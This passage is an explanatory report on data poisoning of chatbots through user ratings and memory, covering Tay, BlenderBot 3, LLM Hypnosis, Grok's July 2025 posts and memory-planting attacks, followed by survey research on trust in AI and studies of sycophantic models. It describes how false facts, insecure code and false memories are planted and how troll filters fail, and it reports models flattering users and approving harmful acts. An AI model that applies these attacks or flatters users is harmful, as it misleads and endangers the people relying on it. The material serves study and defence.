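A few dishonest ratings can outnumber the honest ones on a narrow topic, because users rate few answers and most of those ratings concern something else. Suppose a million messages produce 6,000 ratings, of which three are for answers about a particular medicine. Someone who adds 30 more ratings of such answers then supplies over 90% of the feedback on that medicine. Honest ratings generally do outvote a few dishonest ones on questions that many people's ratings address, such as whether answers should be shorter.

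Attackers were exploiting systems that learn from users before chatbots learned from ratings. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) surveys attacks on classifiers such as spam filters. The most common form of data poisoning Bursztein saw was "model skewing", in which attackers pollute the training data to move the line between good and bad content in their favour. For example, a spammer might open many accounts and mark his own messages as legitimate.

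### What Tay repeated and what it learned

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a teenage American girl, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), Tay posted more than 95,000 tweets within 16 hours, and enough of them were abusive that Microsoft suspended the account. Many of its worst tweets required no learning, although people often cite Tay as a bot that learned bigotry from its users.

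Tay had a function that made it repeat whatever a user told it to. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructed the day's events from Twitter and 4chan, an anonymous message board. 4chan users began trolling Tay at about eleven in the morning, with little effect. Nearly six hours later, someone stumbled on the repeat function, and within minutes instructions for using it were on 4chan. Trolls then shared pictures of Tay's tweets. The blogger first wrote that Tay had learned the repeated phrases and reused them in later conversations, but withdrew the claim after finding no evidence for it.

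Microsoft's account is compatible with this but vague. The day after the launch, the company attributed some inappropriate responses to Tay's learning, Ingram (2016) reported. A day later, Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) said that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability that the company had overlooked, but did not say what the vulnerability was.

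Tay also gave some offensive replies without any such request. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism." IEEE Spectrum takes this as a sign that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language. The blogger thinks it was an ordinary blunder by a program assembling sentences from a large body of text. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) describes an obscene reply that its reporter got after very little provocation, and blames the tweets on which Microsoft had trained the bot. Nobody outside Microsoft could settle the matter without access to Tay's code. So although Tay is good evidence that hostile users can find a weakness within hours, it is a poor guide to what a model learns from them.

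Exploring Possibility Space also quotes a programmer whose chatbot turned racist a day or two after he switched it on. Judging by the logs, a single abusive user was responsible. Months later the bot had improved, but it still occasionally made racist remarks.

### BlenderBot 3 and its trolls

Meta expected trolls when it launched BlenderBot 3 in August 2022. The company wanted the chatbot to improve through conversations with the American public, and Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, set out a plan for this. Within days, Fortune (2022) reported that the bot had repeated stereotypes about Jews. The bot could not have learned these from users' ratings, because Meta had so far only collected the conversations for later training. Such replies were also rare. According to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), users flagged 0.11% of an early set of 260,000 messages as inappropriate.

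Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, then studied the first three months of data. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, though they admit this cut-off is fairly arbitrary. About 30% of participants had such conversations.

Even so, hostile users' ratings carried some information. In adversarial conversations, paid crowdworkers judged that 81% of the replies users had liked were good, compared with 77% of unrated replies. In ordinary conversations, the figures were 92% and 85%. Rudeness to a chatbot is therefore a poor sign that someone is lying about its answers, and a developer who discarded all feedback from abusive users would lose honest ratings.

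Meta's filter used the ratings instead. It trained a model on part of the data, used that model to predict each user's remaining ratings, and dropped users whose ratings differed from the predictions too often. The table shows how well the resulting reward models distinguished good replies from bad ones.

| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Users' ratings | 80.7% |
| Users' ratings, without suspect users | 82.0% |
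| Crowdworkers' judgements | 88.8% |
| Crowdworkers' judgements and filtered ratings | 89.2% |

The crowdworkers' judgements, about 23,000 in all, worked much better than the 94,000 ratings from users. The comparison somewhat favours the crowdworkers, since they also supplied the correct answers for the test. The finished model, BlenderBot 3x, gave good replies 94.4% of the time, up from 85.3%, but the filter probably contributed little to this improvement because training also used the crowdworkers' judgements and existing safety data.

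*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested when such filters work by simulating users, so the researchers knew which ones were trolls. The users labelled messages as safe or unsafe, and a classifier learned from the labels. In two of the settings below, half the users were trolls. Ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time. "Gaslight" trolls submitted only subtly unsafe messages and labelled them all safe. The figures are the classifier's error rates.

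| Filter | No trolls | Ordinary trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Removes suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Removes suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Removes both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 4% | 8% | 5% |

The combined filter recovered most of the accuracy lost to ordinary trolls, but nearly half of the examples it removed were not ones it was meant to catch. All three filters made things worse against gaslight trolls. These filters learn what normal labels look like from the same data they are supposed to clean, and in this data nobody had labelled a subtly unsafe message correctly.

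### Planting false facts through ratings

A more precise attacker promotes one chosen falsehood. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can work even for someone with only an ordinary user's access, who can write prompts and rate the answers but cannot write the answers or access the training data. The attacker gets the model to state the falsehood, then rates that answer highly. After retraining, the model may repeat the falsehood to people whose prompts contain nothing suspicious.

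The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 ratings, including 200 from the attack. They used KTO, the method Williams and colleagues used to train their manipulative chatbots. One target was an invented animal called a wag. Before training, the model chose the false statement that wags exist over the statement that they don't 5% of the time. After training, it chose the false statement 51% or 65% of the time, depending on the version of the attack. Writing the false answers straight into the training data, which a user can't do, raised the rate to 97%.

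Honest ratings did little to counter the poisoned ones. In a test with false financial headlines, 1,000 poisoned ratings raised how often the model chose the false headline from 27% to 85% when mixed with 2,000 ordinary ratings, and from 32% to 73% when mixed with 10,000. The revised paper describes the second mixture as one poisoned rating per hundred, but the first version's figures make it one per ten. The ordinary ratings concerned other subjects, so they didn't contradict the false headlines. The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share, a pattern that *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) also reports for poisoned training data.

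However, choosing between two statements is much easier for a model than producing one. When the researchers asked what a wag was, or what had happened in the markets, the model mostly gave the same answers as before the attack. It gave false answers only in a preliminary run where 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were poisoned, and then only 16% of the time. Insecure code was the worrying exception. With the standard 200 poisoned ratings, the model left out a security check in 60% of its open-ended solutions. It could already write code with or without the check, so the ratings only had to make the insecure version more likely.

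General knowledge scores barely moved in any of these experiments, so a developer who checked only those would have noticed nothing.

The attack also depends on favourable assumptions. Hundreds of ratings from one person must all reach the training data unfiltered. The ordinary ratings came from a dataset that Zephyr's developers had already trained it on, so those ratings were unlikely to change the model much. The researchers did not test a commercial system, although they warned the major providers. The training method may matter too. With DPO, they report a rate of only 11% on the two-way choice, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the effects as comparable.

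Later work with DPO found a similar gap between learning a preference and acting on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the training pairs to make models speak negatively about AI. The models came to prefer the planted answer in nearly all of those pairs, but that preference carried over only partly to new prompts. More of the same training may not remove a poisoned preference. *DPOison-VL* (2026) poisoned 8% of the data for a model that handles images, and the effect persisted through five passes over the data.

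### Grok's offensive posts in July 2025

Users can also steer a model without retraining. On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. In a statement reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI said the underlying model had not changed and blamed an update to software that ran before it. Outdated code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, for 16 hours.

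xAI said that Grok had also received unintended instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. As a result, according to ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts*, it gave "unethical or controversial opinions to engage the user". Musk's own explanation, quoted by PolitiFact, was that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated".

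This account is xAI's own, and it doesn't show how much users' posts were to blame and how much the instructions were. If it is accurate, filtering ratings would not have helped, because ratings were not involved. xAI's remedy was to remove the code, which is simpler than finding the extremist posts a model has learned from and retraining the model.

### False memories

A note planted in an assistant's stored memory can affect conversations months later without any retraining. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to exploit this with web links that open an assistant with a pre-filled prompt to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. *Manipulating AI Summarization Features* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Microsoft's count of more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies. The count does not show how many of these attempts succeeded.

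*Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes hostile text that got ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store invented facts about their users. Those facts could influence answers after the text was gone. Warnings in the assistants' instructions worked inconsistently.

A false memory usually harms one person, but when many users share a memory store, as they may with a company's customer service agent, what one user plants can influence the answers that all later users get. *SMSR* (2026) cites an earlier attack on shared agents that planted its text about 98% of the time. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) considers such attacks impractical because the attacker would need someone else's login to reach the agent. That objection holds for a personal assistant, but every customer is allowed to use a shared one. An outsider can also plant false memories through web pages and other material that an agent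 reads while working, and *MemoryDojo* (2026) tests how far such poisoning carries from one task to the next.

Keeping each user's notes separate would limit the damage, but the agent couldn't apply what it learned from one customer to the next. Storing less involves a similar tradeoff. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving memories freely makes agents better at long tasks but also easier to poison.

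### Defences and their cost to honest users

Developers who learn from ratings have four main defences, each with a way round it and a cost.

| Defence | How an attacker can respond | What honest users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting each user's influence | Open more accounts | Frequent raters count for less, and anonymous ones may have to log in |
| Weighting users by reputation | Rate honestly for a while first | Newcomers and dissenters count for less |
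| Rejecting outliers | Choose a subject that few others rate | Reports of rare faults look suspicious |
| Delaying updates | Wait | Real faults take longer to fix |

If an attack needs 200 ratings and each account can contribute five to a round of training, the attacker needs 40 accounts. That is a minor obstacle unless accounts are difficult to open. Chatbot Arena, the public voting site, faces the same problem with its rankings. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found in simulations based on 1.7 million past votes that a few hundred new votes could improve a model's position. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that it would take about a thousand, and describes defences developed with the site, including logins and tests to exclude bots. According to that paper's analysis, these defences make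 an attack substantially more expensive, which may be enough to deter a prankster but not a company selling a model.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls for training in which nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. This would discourage someone who likes short answers from voting down every medium-length one to pull the average towards their taste. It would do less to stop someone who sincerely wants the model to spread a falsehood, since they have no need to misreport anything.

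An attacker may not need to rate anything. In the simulations of *The Like Trap* (2026), AI agents used a feed that recommended posts similar to those they had liked. The attacker planted posts in five stages. The agents liked many posts from the first two stages, and posts from the last stage appeared mainly after 100 rounds. Checking the reputation of whoever clicked "like" would not reveal the attack, because the likes came from its victims.

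A longer gap between model updates helps only if someone uses it to check the ratings and the model. Hilel and colleagues poisoned a model that learned in batches, and waiting another month would have left the same 200 ratings in the data. But a developer who retrains every few hours, as Cursor did, has little time to investigate a strange cluster of ratings or run thorough checks before release.

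Reputation and outlier filters carry the greatest risk of silencing honest people. In Ju and colleagues' benchmark, half the users were trolls, far more than most products would have. If only 1% of 100,000 raters were trolls, a filter that caught 83% of them but also flagged 5% of everyone else would remove 830 trolls and 4,950 honest users. A filter that flags people for disagreeing with the model's predictions will tend to remove honest users whose needs, dialect or knowledge are unusual.

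Patients with a rare illness who keep voting down an assistant's description of it look much like people campaigning against a correct answer, because both groups are small, agree among themselves and disagree with the model. Someone has to check whether the patients are right before the system treats their votes as an attack or learns from them.

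## What trust in AI is and how far adoption depends on it

People who learn that an assistant flatters its users, or that outsiders can plant falsehoods in it, have good reason to trust it less, but they may keep using it. In many countries, more people now use AI while fewer say they are willing to rely on it, even though companies and governments often treat trust as a condition of adoption.

### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and adoption

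Trust is an attitude, the willingness to depend on a system one cannot fully check. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, the quality of deserving trust. Reliance is acting on the system's output, whatever one thinks of it. Adoption means that a person or organisation starts using a system and keeps using it. These invented cases show how one can occur without another.

| Case | Trustworthy? | Trusted? | Relied on? | Adopted? |
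|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital makes a nurse follow an accurate triage program that she doubts | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A patient regularly follows a chatbot's confident but wrong advice about medicines | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A lawyer drafts with a chatbot that invents cases, and looks up every case it cites | No | No | Only after checking | Yes |
| A translator thinks highly of an accurate translation program but prefers to do the work herself | Yes | Yes | No | No |

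Studies also find gaps between how much people say they trust AI and how they respond to it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews cases in which people say they trust an AI system but don't use it, perhaps because new technology makes them anxious or the risks seem high. In one cross-cultural study, by contrast, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but changed their judgements by similar amounts after hearing from either. Asking people whether they trust AI can therefore miss how much it influences them.

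Some philosophers object that nobody can trust AI. In their view, trust requires the other party to have goodwill or to respond to commitments, so we can only rely on a program, as we rely on a chair. They may be right about what AI is, but people still treat it as something they can trust. In one study, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Everett and colleagues also describe a practical worry that calling AI trustworthy may shift responsibility from the developer to the product.

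### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Much of the research on trust in AI borrows from a theory of trust between people who work together. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, even if you can't monitor or control them. In this model, trustworthiness consists of ability (competence in the relevant area), benevolence (wanting to do good to the person trusting them) and integrity (keeping to principles that person accepts). People also differ in how readily they trust others in general.

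A flattering assistant may be able to write excellent code, and its praise may look like benevolence. But if it praises every plan it is given, most people would say it lacks integrity. The user who gave ChatGPT deliberately weak business ideas was testing its integrity, not its ability. Benevolence is the hardest of these qualities to apply to software, but it makes sense for the developer, which may want to help its users or mainly to keep them coming back.

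### Calibrated trust

In 2004, John Lee and Katrina See adapted ideas about trust between people to automation. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Trust can rest on how well the system performs, how it works and what its designers made it for. Lee and See wanted trust to be calibrated, meaning that it matches how reliable the system is. People who trust a system too much accept its errors, and those who trust it too little miss out on its help. Everett and colleagues cite simulated flight tasks in which people made more errors with AI recommendations than without them.

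No single level of trust is right for everything a general-purpose chatbot does. Suppose it answers 98% of grammar questions correctly but only 70% of questions about drug interactions. Someone who asks mostly about grammar will find it right nearly every time, and may trust it too much about medicines. Training on user ratings can make it even harder to judge how much to trust the chatbot, because it can make answers more convincing without making them more accurate.

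### The technology acceptance model

The technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis proposed in 1989, is the best-known theory of why people take up a technology, and it originally left trust out. It holds that people's intention to use a technology depends on how useful and how easy to use they think it is, and that this intention predicts whether they use it (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *A Meta-Analysis of Key Influencing Factors and Their Effects on User Trust*). Later versions call these beliefs performance expectancy and effort expectancy, and add other factors such as pressure from friends and colleagues.

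Researchers have since added trust to models of adoption, but they disagree about whether it is a cause or a result of finding a technology useful. *Factors influencing medical students' adoption of AI educational agents* describes a model by Gefen and colleagues in which trust makes a technology seem more useful, which strengthens people's intention to use it. In other models, people trust a technology because they find it useful. Reassuring people could increase adoption if Gefen and colleagues are right, but if trust follows from usefulness, a developer would do better to improve the product.

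### How well trust predicts the intention to use AI

*The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence* (Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues, 2026) combined 40 studies of 36,403 people. In its model, trust predicts the intention to use AI with a coefficient of 0.43, meaning that when trust is one standard deviation higher, intention is 0.43 standard deviations higher, with the other factors in the model held constant. General attitudes towards AI predict intention about as well, at 0.40. Perceived usefulness predicts trust with a coefficient of 0.75.

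These results depend on combining studies that measured different things. The model has five variables, so each of the 43 datasets could have supplied ten correlations, or 430 in total, but Samaniego Cho and colleagues had only 110. The model also includes usefulness and performance expectancy as separate causes, although they are nearly the same belief.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar link in 65 papers on AI assistants, covering 44,803 people. The correlation between trust and intention was 0.41, so the two shared about 17% of their variation. Trust was about as closely related to how well the product performed (0.43) as to how useful people found it (0.42). Results varied greatly between studies, and at least one earlier study had found no significant link between trust and intention.

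The link looks stronger in medicine. *Predictors of Health Care Practitioners' Intention to Use AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports a correlation of 0.73 between trust and clinicians' intention to use the systems, compared with 0.66 for performance expectancy. Both figures are corrected for unreliable questionnaires, which raises them. Even so, it would make sense for trust to matter more to a doctor choosing a treatment than to someone asking a chatbot for a recipe.

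But even in medicine, trust may explain only a small part of why people who expect AI to be useful intend to use it. *The Risk Paradox and Trust-Mediated Adoption of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) pooled 55 samples of health professionals and students. Performance expectancy, the belief that AI will be useful, had a direct link of 0.31 with intention to use it and an indirect link of 0.10 through trust. By this estimate, about three quarters of the total link did not run through trust. After accounting for the other factors, people who saw more risk were not significantly less likely to intend to use AI.

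Intending to use a technology is also different from using it. *Generative AI Acceptance in Higher Education (2026)* pooled studies of universities and found that intention predicted use with a coefficient of 0.52. At that level, many people could intend to use AI and not do so, or use it without having planned to.

### A survey of 47 countries

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest surveys of trust in AI, covering 48,340 adults between November 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. "Regularly" included even people who used AI once every few months, and only 38% used it every week or every day.

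At least 20% of people must therefore have used AI regularly without being willing to trust it. The true share is probably higher, since some people who trust AI don't use it. Not all of these users actively distrust AI. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) describes more than half of people as unwilling to trust AI, but that figure combines the 35% who were unwilling with the 19% who were neither willing nor unwilling.

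The gap between use and trust also arises partly because people weren't always asked about the kind of AI they used. Each person was randomly assigned to answer about generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring, or AI in general, so a daily user of ChatGPT might have been asked whether they trusted a program that screens job applicants. But even among people asked about generative AI, only 44% were willing to trust it.

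| Share of people who | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI at least every few months | 58% | 80% |
| Are willing to trust AI systems | 39% | 57% |
| See AI systems as trustworthy | 52% | 69% |
| Accept the use of AI at least moderately | 65% | 84% |

People who trust AI more also tend to use it more, with a correlation of 0.48 across individuals. Some countries are clear exceptions. Finland had the lowest trust, at 25%, but 55% of Finns used AI at least every few months. In Hungary, more than half of people were willing to trust AI, but only 50% used it that often.

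People had more faith in AI's ability than in its safety. Across all countries, 65% thought AI systems gave accurate output and a helpful service, while 52% thought they were safe, secure and ethical. This gap fits Mayer and colleagues' distinction between ability and the other grounds for trust, and helps explain how someone can find a chatbot useful and still be wary of it.

The researchers matched each country's sample to its population by age, gender and region, with some exceptions. But they recruited people through online panels, and half the sample had been to university. Graduates use and trust AI more than other people do, so the survey may overstate both use and trust. KPMG, a consultancy that promotes its own "Trusted AI" approach to clients, helped fund the research, although the university team says it worked independently.

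### What predicts trust and acceptance

Gillespie and colleagues also built a statistical model of trust and acceptance, in which trust predicted acceptance with a coefficient of 0.43. In the table, larger numbers mean stronger links, and negative numbers mean that trust or acceptance is lower when the factor is higher. The last column, calculated from the published figures, adds each factor's direct link with acceptance to its indirect link through trust.

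| Factor | Link with trust | Direct link with acceptance | Total link with acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in institutions and existing safeguards | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Expected benefits | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Knowledge of AI, including training | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Concern about risks | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.08 |

People's confidence in laws, governments and companies was by far the best predictor of their trust in AI. If the link is causal, a developer could lose trust through its conduct as well as its product. But overlap between the survey questions probably makes the link look stronger than it is. The institutional factor includes confidence that organisations will develop and use AI in the public's interest, which is close to trust in AI itself. This overlap would also help explain why the statistical model accounts for 79% of the variation in trust, which is remarkably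 high for a survey of attitudes.

The model also predicts acceptance, meaning approval of AI's use in society, rather than whether people use it themselves. Trust correlated at 0.70 with acceptance but only 0.48 with use. People can approve of AI in hospitals without ever using a chatbot, or use one every day at work despite disapproving of it.

### Rising use and falling trust

Gillespie and colleagues had asked some of the same questions in 17 countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out.

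| Average across 17 countries | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to rely on AI systems | 52% | 43% |
| See AI systems as trustworthy | 63% | 56% |
| Worried about AI | 49% | 62% |
| Employees who use AI at work | 54% | 67% |
| Employees who say their organisation uses AI | 34% | 71% |

Employees' use of AI rose in all 17 countries, while willingness to rely on it fell in 12. The two surveys had different respondents, so they don't show whether individual users lost trust as they gained experience. New users may have been more sceptical from the start. Many respondents in 2022 may also have been thinking of quite different products.

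The researchers suggest that people became more aware of AI's limitations as they used it. If so, some of the decline in trust may have left people better calibrated, since a user who has caught a chatbot inventing facts should trust it less. An opinion survey can't show whether trust is too low, because it doesn't measure how reliable the systems are.

Attitudes in the United States were still mostly negative in 2026. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys that recruited people at random. In the Pew Research Center's June survey, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. That ratio of more than five to one was up from about two to one in 2021. The Quinnipiac poll in March found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good, and that more Americans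 were using it than before.

These questions concern AI's effects on society, so they measure something broader than trust in a particular product. *Public Opinion* (2026), from Stanford HAI's AI Index, reports that 84% of AI experts in the United States, but only 44% of the public, expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years. Distrust also extends to the executives who promote AI, according to Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026).

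YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons use AI every week despite concerns about privacy and trust. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, about the same share of Britons had used it at least every few months. This suggests that use has become more frequent, though the two surveys asked different questions of different panels.

### Whether adoption depends on trust

Professor Nicole Gillespie, who led the 47-country survey, calls trust "central to sustained acceptance and adoption". The correlation between trust and use supports her claim, as do the reviews of people's intentions. The claim could still hold when use rises while trust falls, because AI might have spread faster if people had trusted it more.

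The competing explanation is that people use AI because it is useful, because their employers encourage it, or because products they already have now include it. Habit may then keep them using it. On this view, low trust makes people uneasy about AI but seldom stops them from using it.

The reasons people give for avoiding AI support this second explanation. In the 47-country survey, 27% of employees never used AI at work. Of these, 58% said AI tools weren't helpful or needed for their jobs, and only 12% said they didn't trust them. By their own account, distrust kept about 3% of all employees from using AI at work. The share could be higher, since some of the 19% of non-users who preferred to work without AI may have distrusted it. The question also missed people who use AI only for unimportant tasks because they don't trust it with anything else.

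*The AI Adaptation Gap in Higher Education (2026)*, a survey of 1,254 university students and staff, found a similar pattern. How much people used AI was more strongly associated with how useful they found it (coefficient 0.32) and how competent they felt (0.27) than with how much they trusted it (0.11). People who thought their university had clear AI policies trusted AI more, but they did not use it more once the analysis accounted for other factors. Reassurance from an institution may therefore increase trust without increasing adoption much.

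The role of employers is less clear. In the 47-country survey, 77% of employees said their organisation used AI, and half worried about being left behind if they didn't use it. But among employees who used AI at work, 70% used free public tools and only two in five used tools their employer provided, so many had apparently chosen AI for themselves.

AI features built into other products are the clearest case of adoption without trust. About 90% of respondents used social media, but 47% didn't know that it relied on AI. Those who didn't know can hardly have decided to trust the AI before using it.

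On balance, people don't need much trust to try AI or use it for everyday tasks, and usefulness explains this kind of adoption better than trust does. Trust may matter more to how long people keep using AI and what they use it for, but the surveys measure both poorly. Frequent return visits are therefore weak evidence that users trust a product. Users may leave as soon as a rival offers something equally useful that they trust more.

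### What correlations leave open

Surveys taken at one moment can't show whether trust leads to use or the reverse. A person may start using a chatbot because a colleague recommends it, and begin to trust it only after finding that it works. Enthusiasts may also give a chatbot high marks for trust, usefulness and intention to use it, which would produce strong correlations even if none of these caused the others.

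The small coefficient for trust in the university survey comes from comparing people who find AI equally useful. If trust makes AI seem more useful, as in Gefen and colleagues' model, this comparison leaves out part of trust's effect. If people instead trust AI because they find it useful, it is correct to remove the effect of usefulness. The survey's data can't show which is true.

An average can also be a poor guide to any particular product. The review of university studies calculated how widely results might vary in new settings, and for four of the six relationships the range included zero. Most of the evidence is also self-reported. A stronger test would give randomly chosen people information that changed their trust in a product but not its usefulness, then record everyone's use of it for several months.

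### When people cannot check

Trust matters most when people can't check what an AI system does. Suppose a correct answer saves someone 30 minutes, checking any answer takes 5 minutes, and acting on a wrong one costs an hour. If the user thinks that a share *p* of the answers are wrong, the expected gain in minutes is

$$30(1-p) - 5 \quad \text{with checking}, \qquad 30(1-p) - 60p \quad \text{without}$$

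| Share of answers the user thinks are wrong | Gain with checking | Gain without checking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 40% | 13 minutes | −6 minutes |

A user who thinks 40% of a system's answers are wrong still gains by using it if they can check the answers, but would do better to avoid it if they can't. Low trust therefore needn't stop someone from adopting a coding assistant whose work they can test, but it could stop them from adopting a system whose mistakes they would discover too late.

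Delegating actions often falls into the second group. An agent may send an email, pay a bill or delete a file before its user can see that something is wrong. The user could approve every step, but would then lose much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

Medical advice is also hard for patients to check, but surveys seem to disagree about how much people trust AI in healthcare. *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains* cites research showing greater scepticism about AI in high-stakes areas such as healthcare. In the 47-country survey, however, healthcare was the most trusted use of AI in 42 countries, and 52% of people were willing to trust it. This may be because Gillespie and colleagues described a system that doctors use to inform their decisions, so people could count on the doctor to catch its mistakes. The answers don't show whether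 people would trust a chatbot that advised them directly.

People don't always check what AI gives them, even when they could. About two thirds of employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. Some may have trusted AI too much, but others may have been short of time or thought the task unimportant.

Employees may share company data with AI tools they don't trust, because much of the damage from a leak would fall on their employer or its customers. Almost half admitted breaking their organisation's rules on AI, for example by uploading sensitive company information to public tools. Sharing private data may therefore not show trust, even though people can't easily take it back. Gillespie and colleagues treat willingness to share information as one of the two main ways people show trust.

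## How flattery, errors and harm change users' trust

Surveys can show that people who trust AI use it more, but not what makes their trust rise or fall. To find out, researchers have given people chatbots that agree with them, challenge them or answer wrongly, then asked how much they trust the chatbots. Flattery raised trust in some of these experiments and lowered it in others. The effect seems to depend a lot on whether people recognized the flattery.

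### How often models take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, approved of something a user had done or was planning to do. The researchers used a language model to judge the replies and counted approvals as a share of those that clearly approved or disapproved.

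| What users wrote | Number | People's approval | Models' average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for everyday advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48% above people's |
| Accounts of conflicts in which Reddit users had blamed the writer | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful acts, such as lying or forging a signature | 6,560 | None given | 47% |

The study's headline figure is that models approved 49% more often than people. This matches the average of the last column and appears to mean percentage points, which would put the models' approval of everyday actions at about 87%. The second row has a 0% because the researchers chose only posts whose writers Reddit users had condemned. That row therefore shows how often models side with someone a crowd has already judged wrong, not with someone in an ordinary quarrel.

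In July 2026, *Science*, which had published the study, printed a critical letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. According to *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Meng argued that online comments may be a poor guide to how people treat one another in everyday life, where they also flatter. Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right comparison depends on whether people are using AI as an adviser, an editor or a neutral outsider. They had compared the models with outsiders who had no stake in the conflict, and got similar results with online crowdworkers. They left open whether friends would differ from the models more or less than strangers do.

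### Three experiments on personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, and registered their main analyses in advance. In the first two, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had blamed in one of four conflicts from the site. They then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. The first experiment (804 people) also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second (801 people) varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot over eight turns.

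The table shows how much higher or lower people scored with the approving version, on scales from 1 to 7.

| What participants reported | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, author varied | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
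| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

After the live chats, people who had talked to the approving chatbot felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. Across the three experiments, people rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher for quality. In the first and third experiments, trust in the chatbot's ability was 6 to 8% higher, trust in its integrity was 6 to 9% higher, and intention to return was 13% higher. These percentages compare average scores, so the 13% figure does not mean that 13% more people would return, and the researchers did not check whether anyone did.

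Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of messages after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an approving one. This analysis was exploratory, but writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating.

The gain in perceived integrity is the oddest result, since indiscriminate approval suggests a lack of integrity. Participants often called the approving chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the second experiment, those who thought the adviser more objective were more strongly affected by its approval. People trusted the same reply less when told that an AI, rather than a person, had written it, but it changed their judgement about as much either way.

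Nobody established who was at fault in the live chats, so some participants may have been right to feel better about what they did, and a few may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined conflicts partly avoid this problem because Reddit users had already judged them, but participants had less reason to care how those conflicts ended. The experiments also measured intentions straight after a single exchange, and people in other countries may respond differently.

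### Whether people reward agreement or punish criticism

Every chatbot in these experiments either approved or disapproved, so the difference in trust could come from people liking approval, disliking criticism or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a neutral version, but say people often took neutral replies as approval anyway.

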